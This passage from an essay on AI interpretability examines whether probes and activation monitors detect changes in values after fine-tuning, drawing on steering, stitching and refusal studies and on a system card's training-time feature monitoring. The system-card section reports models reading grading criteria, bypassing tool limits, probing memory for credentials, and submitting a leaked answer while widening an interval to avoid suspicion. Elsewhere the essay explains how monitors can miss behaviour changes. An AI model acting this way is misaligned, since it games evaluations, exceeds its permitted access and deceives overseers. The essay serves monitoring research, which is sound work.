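In this example, the developer can fix the problem by noticing that requests within each class also vary in formality, and subtracting that variation before comparing the averages. The difference then becomes (1, 0), and deleting it removes the harm signal. In a real model, the developer doesn't know in advance which accompanying property to look for, so a removal test is a useful check on the direction. The test also has to include inputs where harm occurs without the properties that usually accompany it, or where those properties occur without harm.

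### Features that move the probe and features that move the answer

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested which components of a working probe affect behaviour. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model, 1,600 factual statements and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. At layer 20, a truth direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. A sparse autoencoder split the same activations into 16,384 features.

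The researchers ranked the features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe, and again by how much a small change in its activity would change the model's score for "True" relative to its score for "False". The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one. The overlap stayed close to 12% for shorter and longer lists.

They then subtracted groups of features from the activations and counted how many answers changed. Features high on both rankings changed 13% of answers when the group contained 16 features and 27% when it contained 54. Equally large groups taken only from the probe's ranking changed about 6%, and random groups changed 1%. The model kept giving valid answers, so the interventions had not just broken it. The order was the same when they ranked features on half the statements and tested on the other half, but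 the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%.

Selecting features by the model's sensitivity does not guarantee this result. Removing the features at the top of the sensitivity ranking alone changed only 5.4% of answers, no more than removing those at the top of the probe's ranking. Some of the high-sensitivity features are rarely active, so there is little to remove.

For monitoring, the most important comparison is between changes in the probe's score and changes in the model's answers. Removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe shifted its score by 16% and changed 6% of answers, while removing 16 shared features shifted the score by only 5% but changed 12% of answers. A monitor that tolerated score shifts of up to 10% would have flagged the first intervention and missed the second, even though the second changed more answers.

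The paper's title overstates its findings. Deleting the entire truth direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the probe had found something that affects behaviour. A different set of 16 features, chosen for both their activity and their alignment with the probe, changed 17.6%. Ranking features by the geometry of the probe's weights alone failed. By Jiang's argument, the 18.1% measures the model's dependence on one direction, and the model could depend more on truth if it also encodes truth elsewhere.

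Removing the shared features also did not make the model honest. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The shared features pushed the model towards answering "True", which is a narrower role than controlling whether it deceives.

These results come from one model, layer and task. When Tiwari and colleagues tried the method on a probe for cheating in code, the autoencoder preserved only 26% of the probe's signal, so they could learn almost nothing about the original probe by removing features.

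### Copying values from ordinary inputs

Removal and steering can put a model into states that no input would produce. Interchange reduces this problem by using activations that the model computes from real inputs. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used it on an image model trained to count objects. They ran the model on an image of two objects, A and B, saved its activations, and ran it again with B missing. In the second run, they replaced the activation at object A's position with the saved one and then ran the later layers. If the answer changed from one to two, that activation carried some of the information behind the count.

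Replacing object A's activations in the middle layers changed the answer, even though the object looked the same in both images and probes could read the count only weakly from such positions. In the final layers, probes read the count from the objects' positions with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those activations had no effect on the answer, apparently because the count had already reached the position from which the model produces its output. Because the experiment replaced whole activations, it shows which layers and positions affect the answer, but not which part of an activation is responsible.

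A narrower interchange replaces only the component along one direction or feature. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) uses this method to re-examine two published features in Gemma 2 2B that distinguish well-known films, cities, songs and athletes from obscure ones. One feature is active on unknown names, and steering with it makes the model decline to answer questions about them. Che and Li reproduced this effect, raising the rate of declining from 33% to 79% on 400 questions.

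The steering, however, added a vector about twice as long as the activation itself. When the researchers set the feature to a value near the top of its ordinary range, the rate rose by only 1.5 points, too little to distinguish from no change. They then paired questions about known and unknown names. The model declined 27.7 points more often on the unknown ones, and the study measures influence as a share of this natural difference:

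share installed = (rate after copying the value in − rate before) / natural difference.

Copying the feature's value from unknown names into questions about known ones produced 12% of the difference, or about 3 points. Copying values the other way removed 7% of the difference. Neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. So the feature detects unfamiliar names and can force the model to decline, but it seems to have little influence on whether the model declines in normal operation.

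Adding a third entry to the toy model's activation shows how this can happen. Suppose that this entry never exceeds 4 on ordinary inputs, and that a later part of the network subtracts 10 from the score whenever the entry exceeds 10. Steering the entry up by 20 makes the model decline requests it would otherwise have granted. Deleting the entry's ordinary values, or swapping them between inputs, changes nothing, because ordinary inputs never trigger the subtraction.

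Interchange can have large effects. In a small model, a set of 147 features tracks whether a subject is singular or plural. Copying their values between sentences reproduced about 95% of the natural difference in the model's choice of verb, in both directions. Setting a refusal direction to its average value on refused requests raised refusals by 29 points. The low figures for unfamiliar names therefore reflect something about those features, not just an insensitive test.

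Che and Li also fitted directions for known and unknown names from averages, without an autoencoder, and the results differed between models. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying in the value for unknown names produced 89% of the natural difference, but copying in the value for known names removed only 7%. In Gemma the figures were 27% and 61%. Whether a direction is enough to produce a behaviour is therefore separate from whether it is needed, even when its values stay within the ordinary range. Llama may carry the same information in several places, or its later layers may compensate for the change, so a low figure for removal is weaker evidence than a high one.

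The effect of an intervention also depends on where it is made. Deleting the refusal direction at one layer and token lowered refusals by 5 points, while deleting it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. A claim that a model does or doesn't use a concept is incomplete unless it specifies the layers, token positions and kind of change that the researchers tested.

### Steering without decoding

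Steering can also work when the answer cannot be read from a model's activations. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) extracted a direction for each of 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Each direction was the average activation after 15 worked examples minus the average without any. Adding it to the activations could make a model perform the task without examples. In ten of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the answer could not be read at any layer. In only three did the model encode the right answer but steering fail, which was the pattern Nadaf had expected to find.

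For capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, steering produced the right answer 88% of the time. The logit lens, which decodes an intermediate activation by applying the model's own output matrix, placed the right answer among its top ten tokens in at most 5.6% of cases. But the logit lens is a restrictive decoder, and Nadaf's nonlinear probes recovered answers in five of the ten combinations. These included capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, where the probe's top-ten accuracy was 39.6%. No decoder in the study could recover answers in the other five combinations.

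Without Hewitt and Liang's control, the study would have counted an object's usual colour as decodable in all six models. Nonlinear probes ranked the right colour among their top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time. But the control probes, which were trained on shuffled labels, did at least as well, because there are few colours to choose from.

Steering can work at a layer where decoding fails because the added direction works like an instruction to name the capital, while the decoders looked for the capital itself. Later layers can then work out the answer, so it need not be present at the layer where steering begins. When monitoring fails to read an outcome at some layer, something at that layer may therefore still be able to bring it about.

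### Detecting inputs is a different job

A developer can use a probe to filter out harmful requests even if the model doesn't use the concept of harm that the probe decodes, because the developer's own software blocks the requests with high harmfulness scores.

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, gives an example from medical questions. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes reasons its way to a wrong answer on questions it usually gets right. A probe could detect these failures better than chance, but none of 29 ways of steering the model reliably corrected them. The activations were still useful for deciding when to withhold the model's answer. A probe for correctness had a modest AUROC of 0.61 on new questions, but did better than five standard measures of the model's uncertainty.

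In both cases the probe gives information to someone outside the model, who acts on it. A claim about the model's values is about what the model itself does with that information.

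## Experiments in which training changed behaviour and left the concept readable

Researchers have observed models stop acting on a concept during training while still encoding it. In some experiments, an activation reading of the kind a monitor takes stayed the same, so an activation monitor would have missed the change. In others, only the model's weights stayed the same, so an activation monitor would have detected the change.

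### Harmful requests that the model recognises and grants

Zhao and colleagues, who found that chat models encode harmfulness and refusal at different tokens, also tested what fine-tuning does to the harmfulness encoding. Their reading is a score built from averages. At each layer, they averaged the activations of harmful requests, taken at the last token of the request, and did the same for harmless ones. For a new request with activation h, the score is the average over all layers of

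cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average).

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A positive score means the request lies closer to the harmful examples.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples in which the model complied with a harmful request. The models began to accept harmful requests that were not in the training data. Their harmfulness score on those requests stayed "almost unchanged", however many examples the researchers used.

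A developer who tracked this score would have found r close to r₀ and had no warning that the model had started granting harmful requests. At least by this measure, the part of the model before the point where the reading was taken had hardly changed, so the change in behaviour must have come mostly from later computation.

Zhao and colleagues reasonably count this result as a strength, because they use the score to detect harmful requests. Their detector, Latent Guard, flags any request with a positive score. Before any fine-tuning, the version built on Qwen2 7B caught 75% of harmful requests that had got past the model's refusals through persuasive wording. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe text, caught 17.8%. Because fine-tuning barely changes the score, Latent Guard can keep flagging harmful requests after the model has stopped refusing them.

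The same robustness makes the score a poor check on values, because the more robust a detector is to this kind of training, the less we can learn from it about what the training did.

A second internal signal also survived. The researchers took the average difference in activations between harmless requests and the harmful ones that the fine-tuned model now accepted, measured at the last formatting token before the reply, where activations had tracked the model's decision. Adding this difference to the activations for new harmless requests still made the model refuse most of them, though the effect weakened slightly as the number of training examples grew. So the later layers could still turn a refusal signal into a refusal, but the signal that harmful requests produced was presumably now too weak to trigger one. A developer who repeated only this steering test after the update might have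 wrongly concluded that the model still refused harmful requests.

The evidence that harm itself lost influence is less direct. Adding the harmfulness direction at layer 9 of Llama 3 8B made the model refuse 94% of harmless requests, though the effect was much smaller in the other two models. When the researchers asked whether a harmless request could cause harm, adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally did not. Both tests used the original models. For the fine-tuned models, the evidence is that requests with almost the same harmfulness score as before got a different response.

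It's also unclear how much of a value the models lost. Zhao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may mainly affect the surface style of responses. If so, a fine-tuned model might still weigh harm when it compares two plans or advises somebody on a risky decision, and refusal rates would not show this. But training that weakens refusal for one kind of harm may also weaken it for others, even while the model still encodes each kind separately. In Qwen2, the refusal direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with those for other kinds of harm, compared with 0.6 for the corresponding harmfulness directions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this effect could cause emergent misalignment, in which training on unsafe content in one area makes a model behave unsafely elsewhere.

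A stable score on familiar requests also doesn't guarantee a good reading on unfamiliar ones. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 detector caught between 20% and 51% of unsafe texts, depending on the category. Adding a small number of examples from that dataset, such as 50 from one category, to the harmful average raised this to between 83% and 95%.

### Changes in how a model reads what it encodes

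In the simplest cases, a model keeps computing a quantity and changes only how it turns that quantity into an answer. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, produced this in small transformers. They trained the models to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned them to count b instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could give the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

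Models that had rarely practised counting b's before fine-tuning seem to have learned this shortcut. They did well on new strings that followed the pattern and badly on strings that didn't. A linear probe could still read the number of a's from their intermediate layers. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, which changes the weights in small steps, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and made the model worse at its new task.

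The paper calls such a small addition to an existing ability a wrapper. If there are n a's, the model used to output n and now outputs n + 1. A probe for n gives the same reading in both cases. The researchers mention negation as another possible wrapper, which would resemble the reversed harm weight in the small model described earlier.

The probe's accuracy on the old count did fall when the learning rate was higher and the model had little earlier practice at counting b. The researchers also took somewhat more realistic models that wrote short children's stories and fine-tuned them to stop writing stories with a twist. At the lower learning rate, none of three fine-tuning methods removed much of the information about twists from the activations. After 300 steps of training on twists, one of these models went from writing twists in 12% of its stories to 81%. A comparison model that had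 never seen a twist also started at 12% but needed 3,000 steps to reach 81%.

Counting letters is very different from what language models do for their users. Laubrock looked for changes of readout in six open language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, by comparing each base model with its post-trained version. The models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. These judgements are not values, but each has a known correct answer, so researchers can directly compare what a model encodes with what it answers.

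The study measures how well an answer separates two classes with a quantity from psychology called sensitivity, or d′. It starts from the AUROC of the model's preference for one answer over the other:

d′ = √2 × z(AUROC),

where z converts a probability into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Chance gives a d′ of 0, and an AUROC of 0.76 gives a d′ of 1. A negative d′ means that the model ranks the examples backwards.

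On negated statements, the answers of the base version of Apertus 1.5 8B had a d′ of −0.88, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.27. After supervised fine-tuning, their d′ was 4.54, the highest value that the study could measure with 748 pairs of statements. OLMo 2 7B's d′ rose from 0.80 to 3.36. A probe refitted to each version separated true from false statements perfectly, so its score could not rise when training greatly improved the answers.

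Laubrock also trained a probe on simple statements without negation and applied it to the negated ones, and this reading did change. In the base version of Apertus, the probe had a d′ of −1.43, apparently because its direction tracked whether a city and a country belonged together, regardless of the word "not". After fine-tuning, a probe trained in the same way scored +3.05. The equivalent figures for OLMo 2 were −1.28 and +0.69. A developer would therefore have noticed a change by testing how well the probe carried over to negated statements, but would have missed it by refitting the probe to those statements.

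Post-training mostly made the models' judgements of authorship worse. Averaged over the six model families, the d′ of these judgements fell by 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). The probes still separated human from AI texts well, though some did worse than before at the last token of the prompt. In Gemma 3 4B, the d′ of a refitted probe at that token fell by 0.90 on one set of texts. The evidence that the encoding survived is therefore stronger in the text itself than at the point where the model forms its answer.

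### Stitching two versions of a model together

To find where these changes occurred, Laubrock used model stitching, which feeds the output vectors from the lower layers of one version of a model directly into the upper layers of another. This can work when both versions come from the same pretrained weights, because their layers still encode information in similar enough ways.

In the small model of benefit and harm, stitching can show which part an update changed. The lower part extracts benefit and harm, and the upper part computes benefit − k × harm. Suppose an update lowers k from 5 to 1, so that the model now helps with a request of benefit 3 and harm 1. Combining the old lower part with the new upper part gives 3 − 1 = 2, so the hybrid also helps. Combining the new lower part with the old upper part gives 3 − 5 = −2, so the hybrid declines. The behaviour follows the upper part because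 the update changed that part. If the update had instead made the lower part underestimate harm, the behaviour would have followed the lower part.

Laubrock applied the method to Apertus and OLMo 2, which both have 32 layers, using human-written and AI-written summaries of textbook chapters. The figures are d′ for distinguishing the human summaries from the AI ones.

| Version of the model | Apertus 1.5 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
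|---|---|---|
| Base model throughout | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| Fine-tuned model throughout | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Base layers below, fine-tuned layers above | 0.59 (first 8 layers from base) | −0.01 (first 16 layers from base) |
| Fine-tuned layers below, base layers above | −0.50 (first 8 layers fine-tuned) | −0.48 (first 6 layers fine-tuned) |

The hybrids behaved more like the model that supplied their lower layers than the one that supplied their upper layers, so fine-tuning had changed more than the last step from encoding to answer. For negated statements, the change was in the middle of the network. On a subset of 300 pairs, the fine-tuned Apertus model kept its d′ of 4.15 when its first 8 layers came from the base model. With 12 base layers its d′ fell to 1.33, and with 16 it fell to −0.94, about the level of the base model.

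A change in the early layers is compatible with the claim that training altered the readout, because a transformer processes every token of the prompt in every layer. The early layers encode both the text and the question that follows it, so training can change how the question's tokens take up information from the text without changing the text's own activations much.

This explanation fits the earlier finding that the tokens after the text carried the change from the middle layers on. Laubrock found this using a form of the interchange test that copies activations between two versions of a model on the same prompt. At layer 16, copying the fine-tuned model's activations for the text into the base version of Apertus left its d′ at 0.43, while copying those for the tokens after the text lowered it to −0.42. In the other direction, copying the base model's activations for the text left the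 fine-tuned model near chance, with a d′ of −0.11, while copying those for the tokens after the text raised it to 0.41.

Whether a monitor would have detected a change therefore depends on where it takes its readings. The study fitted probes to one version of a model and applied them to the other. At the text's tokens, the average loss in d′ was at most 0.15 at any depth. Many of these probes were so accurate that small changes would not have shown, but the losses were also small for short chat messages, where such changes could have shown. At the last token of the prompt, in the upper third of the network, the average loss was between 0.7 and 1.9, so a frozen probe there would probably have raised an alarm.

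However, fine-tuning sometimes changed the activations of the text. Copying the fine-tuned OLMo 2 model's activations for a negated statement into the base model at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement, so the base model's later layers could make good use of the new encoding. In the three other models where Laubrock traced the improvement, the largest share that copying the statement's activations produced ranged from 19% to 45%. The study's title, *Represented but misread*, therefore fits the authorship results better than the negation results. A perfect probe score also does not rule out a change in the encoding.

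Stitching does not show what share of the change each half contributes, because one Apertus hybrid did better than both its parent models and another did worse than both. The hybrids stayed close to their parents on factual statements that fine-tuning had barely affected, which suggests that stitching does not generally disrupt a model. But the models did well on those statements, and a small disturbance is more likely to reorder examples when a model is near chance. The d′ values also describe graded preferences rather than decisions. With the plain prompt, the models gave the same one-word answer to more than 95% of the texts in 23 of 36 conditions. A developer who keeps the previous checkpoint could use stitching as a routine check after an update, but would need to compare decisions too.

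### Training the readout on purpose

Comparing released models cannot show which part of their training caused a change. So Laubrock also fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model several times on the same 20,000 conversations. Some runs also included 1,994 judgements of whether news articles came from a person or an AI, with correct labels in one condition and random labels in another.

The model's d′ on separate newspaper texts was −0.06 with the conversations alone and 2.18 with correct labels. On short chat messages, training with correct labels lowered d′ from 0.04 to −0.58, because the features that distinguish AI from human writing in news tend to indicate the opposite in chats. A refitted probe's d′ on the chats changed little, from 1.42 in the base model to 1.32. A developer watching that probe could not have told from it that the model's answers now ranked the chats backwards.

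The model seems to have applied what it had learned about news to the chats. Laubrock fitted a probe to news texts in the original base model and used it to score each chat message. After training with correct labels, the model's answers had a rank correlation of 0.68 with these scores, compared with 0.04 after training with random labels. Simple classifiers based on words or letter sequences predicted the answers less well than the probe did. The base model had therefore already encoded much of what the new readout used.

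A frozen probe can also mislead in the other direction. When the added judgements had random labels, the model's answers on the newspaper texts were at −0.06, the same as after training on the conversations alone. But a probe moved between the base and fine-tuned models at the last token of the prompt lost 0.86 in d′, compared with 0.22 with the conversations alone. The activations had changed considerably, though the answers separated the texts no better or worse.

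This experiment is strong evidence that a small amount of training can set the direction of a readout. It doesn't explain the decline in the released OLMo 2 model, because the run that used only the conversations didn't reproduce that decline. That run used about 2% of the original fine-tuning data and trained small add-ons to the weights, while the official run updated all the weights.

### Toxic content that remains but is rarely triggered

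Sometimes the weights that produce an unwanted output remain in a model, but its activations no longer trigger them. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, described this in GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019. It is an early case study of what preference training does inside a model, and it concerns the feed-forward blocks. Each block consists of thousands of units, and its output is

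m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x).

Here x is the vector that enters the block. Each unit has a vector k that determines which inputs activate it and a vector v that it adds to the residual stream when active. The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into numbers close to zero. Lee and colleagues used a toxicity probe with 94% accuracy to find units whose v pointed in a toxic direction. Many of these vectors made swear words or insults more likely. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's activations reduced the model's toxicity, so the directions affected its output.

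The researchers then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet training barely changed the weights. Each set of weights, including the k and v vectors of the toxic units, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its counterpart in the original model.

Training did make the toxic units less active. Many small changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in x, away from the inputs that activated those units. Suppose that a unit has k = (1, 0) and receives x = (4, 1). The product k · x is 4, so the unit adds about 4v to the residual stream. If training shifts x by (−8, 0), the product becomes −4 and the unit adds almost nothing, even though its k and v have not changed. Lee and colleagues also restored the old behaviour in the trained model, which supports their view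 that training had bypassed the toxic units without removing them.

Comparing weights would therefore have been misleading, because a similarity above 0.99 suggests that nothing important has changed. An activation monitor on the toxic units could have detected the change, since their average activity fell. The experiment shows that stored content can outlast the behaviour it used to produce, but it is not an example of a stable activation reading.

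In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested whether the fall in these units' activity explains the fall in toxicity in GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In the original version of each model, they set the 256 units most closely aligned with a toxicity probe to their average activity in the trained version and changed nothing else. If these units were the whole explanation, the original model's toxicity would have fallen to the trained version's level.

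In GPT-2, the intervention lowered toxicity from 0.545 to 0.465, while the training had lowered it to 0.210. (These scores come from a different toxicity classifier, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones.) The toxic units therefore accounted for

(0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210) ≈ 24%

of the reduction. The share was 16.5% in Mistral 7B, 3.1% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

Most of the effect came from small changes in activity across all the feed-forward units. Between 52% and 58% of the units moved the model's activations away from the toxic direction, and the rest moved them towards it, for a net shift away. Yang and colleagues then copied the activity of every unit in the first group. This lowered toxicity more than training had in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as much in Llama and Gemma, but made the models somewhat worse at continuing ordinary Wikipedia sentences.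 It did not exactly reproduce the training, because it left out the second group.

A developer who monitored only the most obviously toxic units would have seen them change, but this explained little of the change in behaviour. On these figures, an update could produce most of the same change in toxicity without altering those units, and the developer's reading would stay the same.

There also seems to be no single part of a network where a developer should look for such changes. The wrappers that Jain and colleagues found could depend on a handful of neurons, while preference training spread its effect over nearly all of them. Lee and colleagues suggest this may be because preference training penalises a model for departing from its starting point, which would favour many tiny adjustments over a few large ones.

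### An edit that stays in place while the behaviour returns

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, made a known change inside a model and checked whether it survived further training. In five chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, they found a direction associated with refusal and edited the weights so that the layers wrote less along it, or nothing at all. The average refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts fell from 0.90 to 0.06.

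The researchers then fine-tuned the edited models on ordinary instruction data. They estimate that about 0.1% of the answers in this data were refusals. The refusal rate rose to 0.61. In SOLAR 10.7B it rose from 0.04 to 0.62, slightly above its original level of 0.60.

One might expect that fine-tuning had simply undone the edit. To check, the researchers compared the edit E, meaning the change they had made to the weights, with the later change U that fine-tuning made to the same weights. The share of the edit that fine-tuning reversed is

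−(U · E) / (E · E).

This equals 1 if U exactly undoes E and 0 if the two are at right angles. For example, suppose there are just two weights, with E = (−4, 0) and U = (0.03, 2). Fine-tuning then moves the weights half as far as the edit did but reverses only 0.12 / 16, or 0.75%, of the edit. In the real models, the largest reversal across both kinds of edit and both kinds of training in the study was 0.79%, and the average was 0.09%.

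Fine-tuning apparently gave the models other ways to refuse. It changed the weights along the refusal direction 2.9 times as much as along random directions, but in a pattern almost unrelated to the one that the edit had removed. Across 20 runs, the recovery of refusal behaviour was only weakly correlated with the recovery of the direction's original strength (r = 0.23, not distinguishable from zero).

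The behaviour did not always return. After reinforcement learning on a different dataset, the average refusal rate was only 0.07. Because the data and settings differed, this comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning weakens such edits less. Glass and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly the training opposed the edit, since the instruction data contained explicit refusals for the model to imitate. The average results of a second edit, which made answers shorter, support this. The edit cut the mean length from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens, and the mean was still 68.6 after fine-tuning. But in SOLAR the effect on length disappeared completely, even though few examples in the data opposed it, so the strength of the opposing signal can't be the whole explanation.

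The stable reading in this study was a measurement of weights. Glass and colleagues expect that the old refusal direction no longer controls the recovered refusals, but they did not test this, for example by removing the direction again after fine-tuning. If they are right, a monitor that reads refusal along the old direction would underestimate how often the model refuses.

That error would be fairly harmless, since the model would be safer than it seemed. The same mechanism would be more dangerous if a developer edited a model to suppress deception and later checked only that the edit was still in the weights. Routine fine-tuning could have restored the deception by another route, and the check would still pass.

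Of these experiments, only the two on refusal come close to testing a value. Neither measured, both before and after training, how much the encoded harmfulness of a request influenced refusals. The table shows what each study established.

| Study | What stayed the same | What changed | How the researchers tested influence | Value or narrow behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Harmfulness score; ability of the refusal direction to cause refusals, slightly weakened | Acceptance of harmful requests | Steered with harmfulness before fine-tuning and with refusal before and after | Refusal of harmful requests, which may reflect a value |
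| Jain and colleagues | Probe readings of the old ability, mainly at low learning rates | Answers to the counting task; twists in stories | Deleted neurons in the counting models | Narrow abilities |
| Laubrock | Many refitted probes; frozen probes on the text | Answers; frozen probes at the last token | Stitched layers and copied activations between versions | Factual judgements |
| Lee and colleagues | Weights, including those of the toxic units | Toxicity; activity of the toxic units | Subtracted toxic directions; restored the old behaviour | Narrow: toxic wording |
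| Yang and colleagues | Weights, nearly | Toxicity; activity across all feed-forward units | Copied units' activity from the trained model into the original | Narrow: toxic wording |
| Glass and colleagues | The edit to the weights | Refusal rate; answer length in some models | Edited the weights before fine-tuning; no test afterwards | Refusal, which may reflect a value; answer length, which is narrow |

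## What developers found when they monitored features during training

The experiments described so far mostly used open models and training runs set up for research. The AI company Anthropic has also monitored features while training one of its own most capable models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company gave only to selected partners because of its skill at hacking, explains how the monitoring worked and what it caught. (A system card is the report on abilities and risks that a developer publishes with a new model.)

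### Searching training transcripts for misconduct

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from about two thirds of the way through the network. It then looked for features that matched a list of worrying concepts, such as deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing it as intended). An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting texts to find these features. Researchers added features that had stood out when they investigated individual transcripts.

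During post-training, developers periodically sampled transcripts of the model at work and recorded each feature's highest activity in each transcript. The pipeline flagged a transcript if this number was in the 99th percentile relative to a comparison set of transcripts. Some high readings were harmless, because a deception feature may also be active when the model reads about deception or writes lines for a dishonest character. So Claude models sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and discarded the clusters with uninteresting explanations. People then reviewed the most concerning clusters that remained.

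Anthropic built the pipeline to find bad episodes among a large number of transcripts. This differs from the procedure described earlier, in which a developer repeats a reading on fixed inputs and looks for a change. A tool can be good at finding bad episodes without showing whether a model's values have persisted.

In one flagged episode, the model searched the file system to learn how its work would be scored, and found the grading criteria. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active during the search. In another, the model concluded it couldn't finish a browser task with the tools it had, so it opened the computer's application finder and used it to run commands. Features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active.

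In a third episode, the task involved deleting files, but a bug in the training setup left the model without a tool for this, so it emptied the files instead. The solution was valid, and someone who checked only the result would have seen nothing wrong. But a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while the model considered this solution. Anthropic was concerned that training on such episodes could teach the model to ignore implied restrictions elsewhere. The company fixed some of the problems the pipeline exposed, but never trained the model on the feature readings. A model rewarded for low readings might learn to misbehave without producing high ones.

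Feature readings can also help distinguish an accident from knowing misconduct. In an internal coding session, an early version of the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an honest mistake. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for possessing privileged information became strongly active. The model then submitted the leaked figure and widened its confidence interval to avoid suspicion. Anthropic did not observe cover-ups of this kind in the final version.

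### Recognising a risk and taking it

In another session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it lacked the credentials, and the user replied that it had managed to do so before. The model then searched the file system for credentials, read the code that handled them, and tried to extract them from a running program's memory. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout and peaked when the model proposed reading the memory.

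The model therefore encoded the risk most strongly at the riskiest step, but took that step anyway. Features associated with persisting after failure and with discovering a reward were also active. Anthropic speculates that the model's drive to achieve the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the risk. If so, it behaved like the small model of benefit and harm with a large weight on benefit, which grants requests even when it accurately encodes their harm.

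### The double effect of the risky-code feature

Anthropic steered with the risky-code feature at various strengths while the model continued the same session. Moderate positive steering, which strengthens the feature, suppressed the model's search for credentials, often because the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Steering in the opposite direction also suppressed the search, but without refusals, because the model didn't consider the risky method and tried ordinary ones. In some other settings, moderate steering made misconduct more frequent, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths.

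Anthropic's explanation is that the feature encodes both a risky action and a negative judgement of it. Weak activity evokes the action, while strong activity triggers refusal.

A toy calculation shows what this would do to a monitor. Let a be the feature's activity, and suppose that the model's inclination to take a risky action is

inclination = 2a − 5 × max(0, a − 3).

The second term is a refusal mechanism that starts to work when a exceeds 3. If the model acts whenever its inclination is above 1, it acts at a = 4, where the inclination is 8 − 5 = 3, but not at a = 5, where it is 10 − 10 = 0, so the higher reading goes with the better behaviour.

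It is uncertain how far the feature behaves like this in normal operation. Steering shows what a feature can do, which can differ greatly from what it ordinarily does, as Che and Li found in their work on unfamiliar names. The suppression began well before steering made the output incoherent, but Anthropic measured steering strength relative to the average length of the activations, not the feature's usual range. The evidence for a built-in negative judgement is also indirect. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature all represent unpleasant, agitated states, but even the closest, such as "hateful" and "disgusted", had cosine similarities of only 0.13.

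### Causal effects that changed during post-training

To find out how post-training had affected misconduct, Anthropic cut off transcripts just before the post-trained model misbehaved, then had both the pretrained and the post-trained model continue them. The post-trained model cheated on tasks and acted overeagerly more often than the pretrained model, but it was somewhat less likely to deceive or take destructive actions. The comparison is rough because the transcripts may already have contained subtle misconduct that influenced the pretrained model.

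The researchers had little success tracing these differences to particular features, partly because the causal effects of individual features "often changed over the course of post-training". They also struggled to find a clear correlation between a feature's causal effect, measured by steering, and the shift in its activity.

The consequences for monitoring are easiest to see in a simplified calculation. Suppose that a feature contributes ea to some behaviour, where a is its activity and e is its effect per unit of activity. If training changes these to a′ and e′, the contribution changes by

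e′a′ − ea = e(a′ − a) + a′(e′ − e).

A monitor that tracks a feature's activity measures the change in activity (a′ − a), but not the change in the feature's effect (e′ − e). If the activity stays at 4 while the effect goes from 0.5 to −0.25, the feature's contribution, which is activity times effect, falls from 2 to −1 and the monitor's reading doesn't change.

So even for a leading model in its actual training, it is unsafe to rely on premise 3 of the argument from stable readings, that a concept keeps its influence for as long as the activations encode it. A developer also could not have found the features that mattered most by looking for those whose activity changed most.

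These findings are suggestive, but Anthropic reports them in a few sentences and doesn't give the number of features, the sizes of the changes or how often an effect reversed. The analyses used earlier versions of Mythos Preview, and the company believes that the aggressive behaviour examined in them is much milder and rarer in the final version. Another possible explanation for the findings is that a feature's direction matches its concept less closely at other points in training, because Anthropic trained the autoencoder on a single snapshot of the model. Steering along that direction could then have a different effect even if the model gave the concept the same weight as before and only the direction representing it had changed.

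In one case, the activity of directions did match their influence on behavior. Steering with directions for careful character traits, such as "cautious" and "perfectionist", made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. In unsteered transcripts, these directions were less active before destructive actions than before comparable moments when the model deliberated. They were also more active in the post-trained model than in the pretrained one, which is consistent with the modest fall in destructive actions.

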